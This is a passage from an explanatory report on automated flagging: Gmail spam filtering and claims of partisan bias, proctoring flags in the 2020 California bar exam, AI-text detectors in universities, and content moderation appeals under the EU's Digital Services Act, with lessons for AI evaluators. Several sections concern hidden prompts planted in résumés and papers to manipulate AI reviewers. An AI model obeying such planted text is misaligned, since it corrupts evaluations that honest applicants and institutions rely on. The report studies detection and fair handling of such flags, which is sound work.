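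Legitimate senders still have trouble. The share of emails that reached Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third, according to data from the email company Validity that Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*. These figures alone don't show how many of the missing emails recipients wanted.

### Republicans against Gmail

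Iqbal and colleagues' study became famous for its comparison between parties. They used 102 accounts to subscribe to emails from 236 candidates, and collected 318,108 emails in five months. In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 8.2% of Democratic candidates' emails to spam, against 67.6% for Republicans. Outlook and Yahoo flagged more Democratic mail, with Outlook's rates at 95.8% for Democrats and 75.4% for Republicans.

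Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points when the researchers compared emails with similar formats or topics. But they couldn't see how other recipients had reacted to each campaign's mail, or where the campaigns had got their addresses, so they couldn't tell whether the gap came from political bias or from the campaigns' bad sending habits. Krebs's spamtrap evidence points to bad habits, although it comes from five years later.

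In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, claiming that Gmail had sent its crucial end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row, which Google denied (Fortune, 2022). The study was central to the RNC's argument, but Iqbal and colleagues objected to how the RNC interpreted it, according to law professor Goldman (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit, and the Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate Republican complaint.

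The WinRed episode revived the dispute. On 28 August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Google replied that its filters apply equally to all ideologies (TechRadar, *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*).

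On 16 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the RNC's lawsuit against Google. Its ruling, *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), leaves open whether the filter was biased. Several claims failed because the RNC didn't use Gmail and had no relationship with Google of the kind that California law requires. The judges also concluded that imposing a legal duty of care towards senders on Google "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering". In March, a group called Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 emails and again reported a bias against Republicans, according to Townhall.

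Google then began letting candidates, parties and political committees apply for verified status on 8 September 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). They must be on an official election register, pass identity checks by a nonprofit organisation, and keep their spam complaints below 0.3% over 14 days. Google had piloted the idea from September 2022 to January 2023, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*.

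How much verified senders gain is disputed. Greenwood's headline describes the program as a way around the filter, but Cocito (2026) writes in *Gmail Verified Sender Program* that it doesn't bypass the filter or guarantee inbox placement. Cocito works for a company that sells software to Democratic campaigns. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the program a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted mail. The trade blog Spam Resource (2026) says the requirements look sound on paper but is waiting to see how they work, perhaps for a whole campaign cycle, before judging them.

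In the same article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted from the New York Times, the Republican strategist Amanda Elliott suggested that the program might show whether emails go to spam because of the sender's party or because of a poor email operation. The program could show this if enough campaigns from both parties join and someone compares campaigns with similar complaint rates. That comparison wouldn't answer the objection in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. The piece grants that the filtering may have been legitimate, but complains that a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication.

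### What carries over to AI evaluators

Graham's decision to count errors against innocent people more heavily also applies to AI evaluators, but institutions can't reuse his numbers. He estimated that deleting a spam message takes about a second, whereas missing a manipulated verdict could deprive an honest applicant of a job. Wrongly rejecting an applicant is also much worse than misfiling most emails. An institution has to weigh these harms for its own decisions.

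His cut-off doesn't carry over either, because the formula treats spam and good mail as equally likely before the filter processes any words. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the message is spam. If only 1% of submissions contain a manipulation attempt, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance of manipulation.

The WinRed case is a warning for employers, because job applicants share résumé templates and agencies much as campaigns shared a donation link. An employer that blocks every résumé that uses one template will reject people who have never heard of hidden prompts. Employers can also easily copy Targeted Victory's test. If a résumé with no hidden prompt is flagged only when it uses a certain template, then the template is triggering the flag.

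Authentication probably helps less, because knowing who submitted a paper doesn't show who added the hidden text. Published rules are easier to adopt and would have helped the author who learned only from a rejection that hidden prompts counted as misconduct.

User correction may be the hardest part of spam filtering to reproduce. Gmail's users know which messages they want, and they can correct the filter every day. An employer rarely learns that it turned away a good candidate, and the candidate may never learn that software flagged the application.

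The spam folder works because most email can wait, but not all of it can. A fundraising appeal found after the election is worthless. Similarly, a conference that wrongly rejects a paper in June can admit the mistake in September, but by then it may have filled the programme. For a flagged paper, the closest equivalent to a spam folder is to let the review continue while somebody checks the flag, so that an innocent author keeps their place in the queue.

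## What did exam proctoring show about acting on flags?

A university or licensing board that suspects cheating eventually has to ask a person for an explanation, whereas an email provider can move a suspicious message to a folder without accusing anyone. When exams moved online in 2020, proctoring software flagged thousands of people, and many had to defend themselves over flags that never led to a finding of cheating.

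### What the software records

Remote proctoring software records people taking an exam at home and flags possible signs of cheating. California and New York used ExamSoft's version for the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes how it works. Examinees photograph themselves beforehand, and the program records audio and video while they write. An AI tool then searches the recording for anomalies, such as an examinee leaving the desk or putting a drink within view. A human proctor also checks the recording without seeing the AI tool's results, and the state decides whether to investigate.

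Other products calculate a score. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* that Proctorio combines sound, head and eye movement, keystrokes and other measurements into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. The teacher chooses how much each measurement counts and can change this even after the exam, so the number of flags depends partly on the settings. Proctorio also compares students with the group average, so unusual habits can be enough for a flag.

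### 3,190 flags and 47 violations

California held its first online bar exam in October 2020. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 of the 9,301 examinees took it online. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* describes what happened next.

| Stage | People | Share of online examinees |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
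| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

Six cases were still pending at that point. If the 47 were the only offenders, 1.5% of the flags were correct, and about 35% of innocent examinees were flagged.

This may slightly understate the accuracy of the software's flags. The State Bar upheld a notice only on "clear and convincing evidence", according to Bloomberg Law, so it may have cleared some people who had cheated. Nobody knows how many of the 5,730 examinees without a flag cheated. Some of the 47 may not have cheated, since the violations included having food or drink in the exam area, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021).

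Before the State Bar sent notices accusing anyone, its proctors cut the list of flagged examinees from 3,190 to 432, according to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020). Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the examinees, told the ABA Journal, however, that the notices went out without any human review. After sending them, the State Bar had managers examine the remaining videos in more depth, which cleared another 379 people. Because the most careful review came last, about eight people who were innocent, or at least not proven guilty, had to defend themselves for every violation the State Bar upheld.

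California bar examinees who received notices had ten days to reply. The possible sanctions included a score of zero and a negative mark on the character evaluation that new lawyers undergo, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. The notices gave only a short summary, such as "No audible sound was detected", and examinees couldn't see the video before replying, according to the digital rights group EFF. The State Bar initially said that people who contested a finding couldn't take the next exam in February while their scores were on hold, but it later let them register.

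Some notices were hard to understand. Reginald Dulaney received one for using an electronic device after his laptop crashed during the first essay and he spent nearly three hours on the phone getting technical help. Another man learned that the facial recognition software had marked him "not present" at exams he had completed, though the State Bar later cleared him.

New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees. At that rate, California would have investigated about 23 people. Both states used ExamSoft, so they probably differed in what they thought justified a notice. New York may have let more cheaters go, but this can't be determined from its figures.

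California's director of admissions, Amy Nuñez, said that more than 3,000 flags were "not alarming" given the number of applicants. Her view is reasonable if staff use flags only to choose which videos to watch. The 432 notices are harder to defend, because the State Bar upheld only about one in nine of them.

### Students who were told to cheat

Bergmans and colleagues, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, wanted to know how many cheats Proctorio would miss. They recruited 30 computer science students for a mock exam and asked six to cheat, five to act nervously and 19 to behave normally. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

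| | Told to cheat (6) | Honest, including nervous (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio rated highly suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| Human reviewer suspected | 1 | 1 |

The researchers then adjusted the settings using their knowledge of who had cheated. For three of the six cheaters, they found no combination that put the student among the 20% with the highest suspicion levels.

Proctorio caught none of the six cheats and flagged none of the 24 honest students, but the samples were small. The results are statistically compatible with it catching up to about 39% of cheats and wrongly flagging up to about 12% of honest students. The cheats were also unusually skilled, and the researchers had asked them to use technical methods and let them compare ideas, so Proctorio might do better against ordinary students. However, the researchers had found in an earlier informal test that it could hardly detect simple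 cheat sheets.

The human reviewers did not help much. They said that watching a whole recording was so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted. They did no more than spot-check recordings with low suspicion levels. This may be why they helped so little, since a reviewer who works this way can dismiss a false alarm but will rarely find something the software missed.

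### Who received the flags

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined whether proctoring software flagged different groups of students equally often. It used records from 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville, where instructors used the program Respondus Monitor.

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
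|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% |

Overall, men and women received similar numbers of flags. Women with darker skin received the most, 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin.

Most of the gap came from the program failing to detect a face and recording the student as missing. The researchers watched the 298 recordings still available to check whether the students' behaviour could explain the gap. They found no significant differences by skin tone in apparent cheating, noise or movement. Students with darker skin were somewhat more likely to be lit from behind or from the side, which may have contributed.

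The researchers saw possible cheating in only 12 recordings, too few to compare groups reliably. The program had given eight of them its lowest priority for review, so an instructor who watched only higher-priority recordings would have missed them. The other four, or 33%, had a medium or high priority, compared with 18% of all students. A difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so it is hard to say that the ratings identified cheating at all.

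The study covers one version of one program, and the group of students with darker skin was small. It also didn't record whether instructors treated anyone differently because of a flag.

### Flags that nobody reviewed

Proctoring companies often answered such criticism by saying that people made the final decisions. In May 2021, ProctorU undermined this defence by announcing that it would stop selling fully automated monitoring. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* (2021) says the company was stopping because schools weren't consistently reviewing the flagged sessions, the flags could unfairly implicate students, and reviewing them made too much work for instructors.

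ProctorU's data showed that schools or testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. A University of Iowa audit found 14%. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours, which is under four minutes per student but more than a working day for the instructor.

In *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work*, ProctorU's chief executive, McFarland (2021), wrote that instructors have 85% fewer incidents to review when a human proctor is involved. ProctorU had a commercial reason to criticize AI-only proctoring, since it continued to sell monitoring by its own staff. The 85% figure measures a reduction in instructors' work and doesn't show how many of the remaining flags are correct.

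In a later article, EFF concluded from the low review rates that schools had been punishing students over unreviewed flags. The rates alone don't establish this, because an instructor who ignored the video may have ignored the flag as well. The evidence is stronger for EFF's claim that adding a human proctor isn't enough. ExamSoft told the US Senate that it already relied mainly on human proctors, and California still cleared about 98% of the people flagged.

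### Dartmouth's computer logs

Dartmouth College's medical school nearly expelled students because of records that weren't designed to detect cheating. According to the Associated Press' *Dartmouth med school drops cheating charges against students* (2021), the school began investigating in early 2021 after a witness reported that students seemed to be using Canvas during closed-book exams. Canvas is a website where lecturers post course materials, and it logs activity.

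The school went back through the logs and charged 17 students in March. It dropped seven cases after at least two students argued that the activity was automatic. A committee recommended expelling three of the other ten and giving the rest lesser penalties, including suspension and failed courses.

A software review by The New York Times found that students' devices could generate Canvas activity when nobody was using them. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) reports that the dean dismissed all the charges in June and apologised. He attributed the decision to new information from the software's provider.

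The students had had little chance to make this argument themselves. Some said they had less than 48 hours to respond, received incomplete logs, and got two minutes to speak at an online hearing. Some also said staff had advised them to plead guilty. The dean had denied this in April and said the students had received all the data behind the charges.

A Dartmouth spokeswoman had said that students admitted the conduct in several cases, according to NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021). But if students believed a confession would bring a lighter punishment, their admissions are weak evidence. Some may have cheated, but the logs couldn't show which ones, and by then the school had no fair way to find out.

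### AI-text detectors in universities

In 2023 Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added a detector of AI-written text. As with the NeurIPS position papers, a lecturer can't confirm the detector's flags by looking at the document. A proctoring video or log, by contrast, shows an event that people can argue about.

According to internal documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. If the referral total and the dismissal rate are both right, ACU dismissed about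 1,500 cases.

ACU also said that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly relied only on the detector's report. One paramedic student asked for further evidence and received a copy of his essay without the highlighting. ACU's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, had advised caution with the detector, and the university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

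Students could wait months to be cleared. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months, during which her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for jobs. She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate position. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to prove their innocence, a practice that ACU says it has ended. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, published in September 2026, draws on a survey that asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced an investigation.

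Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, won such a dispute in court. He had received a zero for a history essay after Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She called the university's finding and its rejection of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", as quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

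CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. The ruling seems to have depended more on how Adelphi treated him. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026) explains that he sued under a New York procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions. According to *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a summary by another law firm, Steptoe, the judge faulted Adelphi for not considering his evidence, which made a meaningful appeal impossible. Newsday reports that Adelphi had argued the professor relied on ten years of grading and the essay's content as well as the detector. The case therefore doesn't establish that universities can't use detectors.

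In October 2026 a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for alleged AI use without going to court, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.

Some universities have rules against relying on a detector alone. The University of Melbourne told the student magazine Farrago that Turnitin's report isn't enough to justify an allegation, but students and tutors said the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice. The University of Sydney lets students use AI in some assessments, so fewer cases depend on a detector.

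AI use is common enough that many flags are probably correct. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI use and 10% were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures come from Turnitin's own system, though, and some of the use was presumably allowed.

Even an accurate detector is likely to wrongly flag some students if it checks their work repeatedly. Suppose it flags 1% of honest essays and a student submits 30 honest essays during a degree. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain students, so the detector would wrongly flag fewer students but flag some of them repeatedly.

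### The case for watching

Leaving online exams unsupervised can also hurt honest students, because a university that suspects cheating may invalidate their exams even though no detector flagged them. Maastricht University invalidated the exams of almost 1,200 students after some had been able to discuss answers in chatrooms, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Texting during exams*. The University of Twente had decided against proctoring because it expected its students to find ways around the software. It later invalidated 280 online exams after lecturers noticed sudden excellent results and identical answers.

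Janke, Rudert and colleagues surveyed students about the hurried move to online exams in 2020 for *Cheating in the wake of COVID-19*. Times Higher Education reported that students were twice as likely to cheat in online exams. Janke suggested that the lack of extra safeguards may have made students think nobody would catch them.

Proctoring seems to change results. In *Cheating in online courses*, Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied two courses that introduced webcam recording for important exams. Bergmans and colleagues report that average scores fell by 10–20%, and they also summarise other studies. In one, with 147 students, those without a proctor scored 14% higher and took twice as long, which would make sense if they were looking up answers. Another found a gap of only 3% and attributed it to the anxiety of being watched. In a third, an online proctor made a difference of 5% on one exam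 and 0.8% on the next.

Lower scores therefore don't directly measure prevented cheating, but anxiety is unlikely to explain a fall of 20%. Most of the Twente students also thought proctoring would deter cheats, even though it had caught hardly any. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. That belief may not last. McFarland argues that students soon realise their teacher can't have watched all the videos before returning the scores the next morning.

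None of this evidence shows that an institution has to accuse many people to deter cheating. The studies compared exams with and without proctoring and didn't test whether 432 notices deter more cheating than 23.

Requiring better evidence before accusing someone can make accusations more reliable, but it will let some cheats get away with it. At the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, 475 of the 811 suspected cases in 2020/21 (59%) proved justified, according to the university newspaper UKrant, compared with 11% of California's notices. But lecturers there said they didn't report cheating they couldn't prove.

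### What carries over to AI evaluators

For hidden prompts, an institution can do the careful review before it contacts anyone, often with little work. In the earlier example of a conference with 25,000 papers, a good detector flagged about 70. If a person spent ten minutes on each, checking them all would take about 12 hours. At California's flag rate, checking the nearly 9,000 flagged papers would take about 1,500 hours, and the organisers would probably start skipping the checks, as ProctorU's customers did.

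The Twente reviewers' habits suggest a weakness in that check. Staff who look only at the passages a detector highlights can correct its false alarms, but their reviews provide no information about what it missed. To find out whether staff ever notice a planted prompt that the detector missed, an institution would have to include some submissions containing one.

Dartmouth made much the same mistake as Auer did at NeurIPS. The activity in its logs was real, but the school was too quick to assume that the students had caused it.

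An institution that judges documents has one advantage over an exam board, which can't recover the score a student would have earned without looking up the answers. An employer can remove a résumé's hidden prompt and score the rest, so it doesn't need to hold up the application for months, the way ACU held up Madeleine's results.

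## What did content moderation show about errors and appeals?

Universities seldom publish how many students they have wrongly accused. Large online platforms publish much more about their mistakes, partly because European law now requires it. They also make so many content moderation decisions, about which posts, videos and accounts break the rules, that even rare errors affect millions of people.

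### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and then has people check them. In 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic kept many of those reviewers at home. The company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove more videos on its own, including some that broke no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to rely more on the software. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

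The first full quarter under this arrangement was April to June. The table combines YouTube's figures with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | less than half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
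| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

Appeals doubled, but removals more than doubled, so uploaders were no more likely to appeal than before. The drop in accuracy showed up only in the outcomes of the appeals, so anyone at YouTube who tracked only the share of removals appealed would have missed it.

Uploaders also had less reason to appeal than usual. Strikes can eventually get a channel removed, but YouTube had mostly stopped issuing them for videos that no person had reviewed. And 44% of the removed videos had no views, so many uploaders may not have noticed or cared.

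The higher success rate can't be attributed to the loss of reviewers alone. YouTube lowered its standard of accuracy at the same time, and people probably uploaded different things during lockdown.

By September YouTube planned to give human reviewers more of the work again, because the software had removed too much. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software in a normal quarter. Their decisions also train the software, so it lost its main source of correction when people did less of the reviewing. Claire Wardle, a co-founder of the nonprofit First Draft, told the Financial Times that AI had become good at spotting violence and pornography but struggled with videos such as a rambling three-hour conspiracy video, which even people might find hard to judge.

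### From appeals to an error rate

It would be easy to read the 50% success rate as meaning that half of YouTube's removals were wrong. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of them, and nobody knows how that small group compares with the rest. If YouTube judged the appeals correctly, the 161,000 reinstated videos were mistakes, which is 1.4% of all removals. The total depends on how many wronged uploaders bothered to appeal:

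share of removals that were wrong = share of removals reversed on appeal / share of wronged uploaders who appealed

| Share of wronged uploaders who appealed | Share of removals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 2.9% | about 50% |

The last row assumes that wronged uploaders were no more likely to appeal than those who had broken the rules. That seems unlikely, since people who think they will win have more reason to try. But the published figures can't rule out any row of the table, so the true error rate could have been 2% or 20%.

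YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, has the same problem on a larger scale. It compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners, who can claim any video that contains their material. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones. Over 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. That is at least 12 million disputes and nearly 8 million wins for uploaders, though the wins could be as little as 0.35% of all claims.

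The 65% is not quite a success rate either, because the company that made the claim can respond to the dispute. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the uploader wins if the claimant drops the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, and loses if the claimant stands by it. Some outcomes may therefore show only whether the claimant replied, rather than whether the claim was valid.

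Low stakes are probably part of the reason so few uploaders dispute claims here too. Copyright owners left the video up and collected advertising money in more than 90% of claims, and for most uploaders that money may be too little to justify a dispute. TorrentFreak takes the higher dispute rate for manual claims as a sign that human involvement triggers more complaints. The rate could also be higher because people handle the harder cases and get more of them wrong, and the dispute rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

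Smaller institutions have the same problem. Suppose an employer rejects 300 applicants over software flags, hears from two of them and finds that both were innocent. It has learned that its process can go wrong, but very little about the other 298.

### Meta removes less

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It would focus its moderation software on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports before acting on less serious ones. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of items it removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake.

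Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the other changes. The company switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, required more confidence before removing content, and in some cases added layers of review. Meta says these changes halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

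These are reductions in the number of mistakes, and a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more careful. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it by sampling removed content and having people label each item again, sometimes with two people and a third to settle disagreements. Unlike the success rate of appeals, this estimate doesn't depend on who complains, but it relies on Meta's own labellers applying Meta's rules and leaves out content the company should have removed but didn't.

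Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. If one or two removals in ten were wrong in December 2024, the error rate has since fallen from 10–20% to 8–9%. That improvement could be large or small, and the early estimate may have used a different method. Much of the fall in American mistakes may have come from removing less content.

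Even at 90% precision, the number of people affected is very large. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that third quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) notes that a software bug later in the year briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

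There is some evidence that leaving more content alone had a cost. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% by Meta's measure of prevalence, roughly the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. Violent and graphic content rose as well, and kept changing afterwards:

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
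|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the news |

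Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that the first of these increases came as Meta was taking down less overall. Meta partly conceded the point in its explanation for that quarter. But it would be wrong to blame the new policy for the whole threefold rise, because Meta also changed how it labels samples during that period and said in March 2026 that AI tools would help produce its next figures. Most other kinds of harmful content stayed about as common as before.

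Adult nudity on Facebook fell instead, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Meta attributes the decline to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. In 2025 it had reported that such models were beginning to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. Raising a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better model can reduce both. YouTube's experience with the software of 2020 is therefore better evidence about letting any software work unchecked than about today's models.

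### False reports as a weapon

A platform that waits for users to report problems depends on their honesty, and some users report content to get a rival punished rather than because it breaks a rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside TikTok's mass reporting problem* (2021) describes software for mass reporting, designed to flood TikTok's moderators with complaints so that they would take down videos and ban the people who made them.

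The largest measurement of organised reporting comes from China, where Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Let's report our rivals*, studied 230 fan groups on the social network Weibo. These groups organise their members to report criticism of a favourite celebrity. They may have produced more than 70 million reports in the busiest month, based on a count of the comments fans left to show that they had taken part. All seven participants interviewed for the study said that after a while they no longer cared much about what they were reporting.

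Such campaigns took down at most 30 million posts and 15 million accounts in a single month. The true figures could be lower because people also delete or hide their own posts. The campaigns appeared to succeed less often over the years, but that doesn't necessarily mean Weibo had become harder to fool. The researchers inferred success from whether a target was still accessible in 2021, and a post from 2016 had had five years to disappear for some other reason, which alone would make the older campaigns look more successful.

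Posts reported by more people were slightly more likely to disappear. To the extent that Weibo counted reports as evidence, it was counting the same opinion repeatedly, because fans who report a post on one person's instruction give a moderator no more information than that person would alone.

Most of the other evidence consists of allegations. Sugebo (2026) reports in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* that Adonay Berhane, an Ethiopian TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers, announced in March 2026 what he said might be his last video, after a wave of removals. He and other Ethiopian creators blame coordinated reporting, and some say people sell it as a service. Sugebo writes that these claims still need verification. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes reporting for profit on Instagram and adds that its effects can be invisible. One user found that her posts stopped appearing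 on Instagram's "explore" page after somebody reported her.

Copyright complaints attract the same abuse. Of the videos that people asked YouTube to remove through its public form in the second half of 2023, over 6% were subject to ownership claims that Google judged to be probably false. The rate of attempted abuse was ten times higher than in tools that only selected copyright owners can use, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Restricting who can complain evidently reduces false complaints, but it also shuts out honest people who don't qualify.

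A conference that invited reports of hidden prompts would probably receive false ones too, perhaps even from a rival who had planted the prompt.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users rights against wrongful removals and against a platform's refusal to act on a report. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account has to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it rests on, whether software detected the content or helped to decide, and how to challenge the outcome. (Senders of deceptive bulk advertising get no explanation.)

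The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it entirely to software. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this doesn't necessarily require a person to review every complaint, since staff could supervise the system at a higher level.

A user can also go to an independent dispute body at little or no cost. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pays the fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to obey the ruling. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints and reports from people who keep submitting plainly unfounded ones. They must also publish indicators of how often their automated tools may be wrong.

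The results so far look like repeated defeats for the platforms. The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the next two from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and the last from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Who decided the complaint | Period | Complaints | Decided against the platform's first decision |
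|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could see the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The averages include companies with very different reversal rates. In the second half of 2025, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46.2%, and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube had reversed 50% in the spring of 2020, but that figure covers only appeals against removals, from all over the world, so the drop doesn't measure any improvement in its first decisions. Reversal rates also depend on who appeals, what they appeal against, and how willing the company is to reverse its decisions.

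The 85.5% is even less useful as an error rate. Only about one dispute reached an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and those bodies often rule without seeing the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions in the user's favour because the platform had not sent the content. Counting those defaults as reversals would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Defaults probably explain a good part of Maynard's figure as well.

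The 59% includes more than wrongful removals. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of cases where they had left content up, 52% where they had removed it, and 35% where they had suspended an account. The last figure rests on fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 people had brought eligible disputes about suspensions. Hughes, who runs the centre, complains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that platforms are usually unable or unwilling to supply the post that led to the suspension.

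Winning a dispute doesn't always help the user. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. The content ended up being handled as User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of its TikTok cases, compared with around 13% of its Meta cases. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision without a ruling, as soon as it had read the user's explanation, which suggests that nobody had looked at the case properly before.

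Platforms have so far applied the rule against abuse almost entirely to people who appeal. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded appeals in the second half of 2025, over 90% of them at YouTube, and only 438 for unfounded reports. Perhaps false reports are harder to prove. Either way, someone who dishonestly reports a rival runs a much lower risk of suspension than the number of false-reporting campaigns would suggest.

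### Papers, essays and job applications

Lawmakers wrote the DSA for platforms, but its statement of reasons would also suit universities and employers. An applicant told which words on which page caused a flag could often recognise them at once as left over from a template. A real manipulator would learn little from the explanation, because they already know what the document contains. An institution with a few dozen flags would have time to write a proper statement for each.

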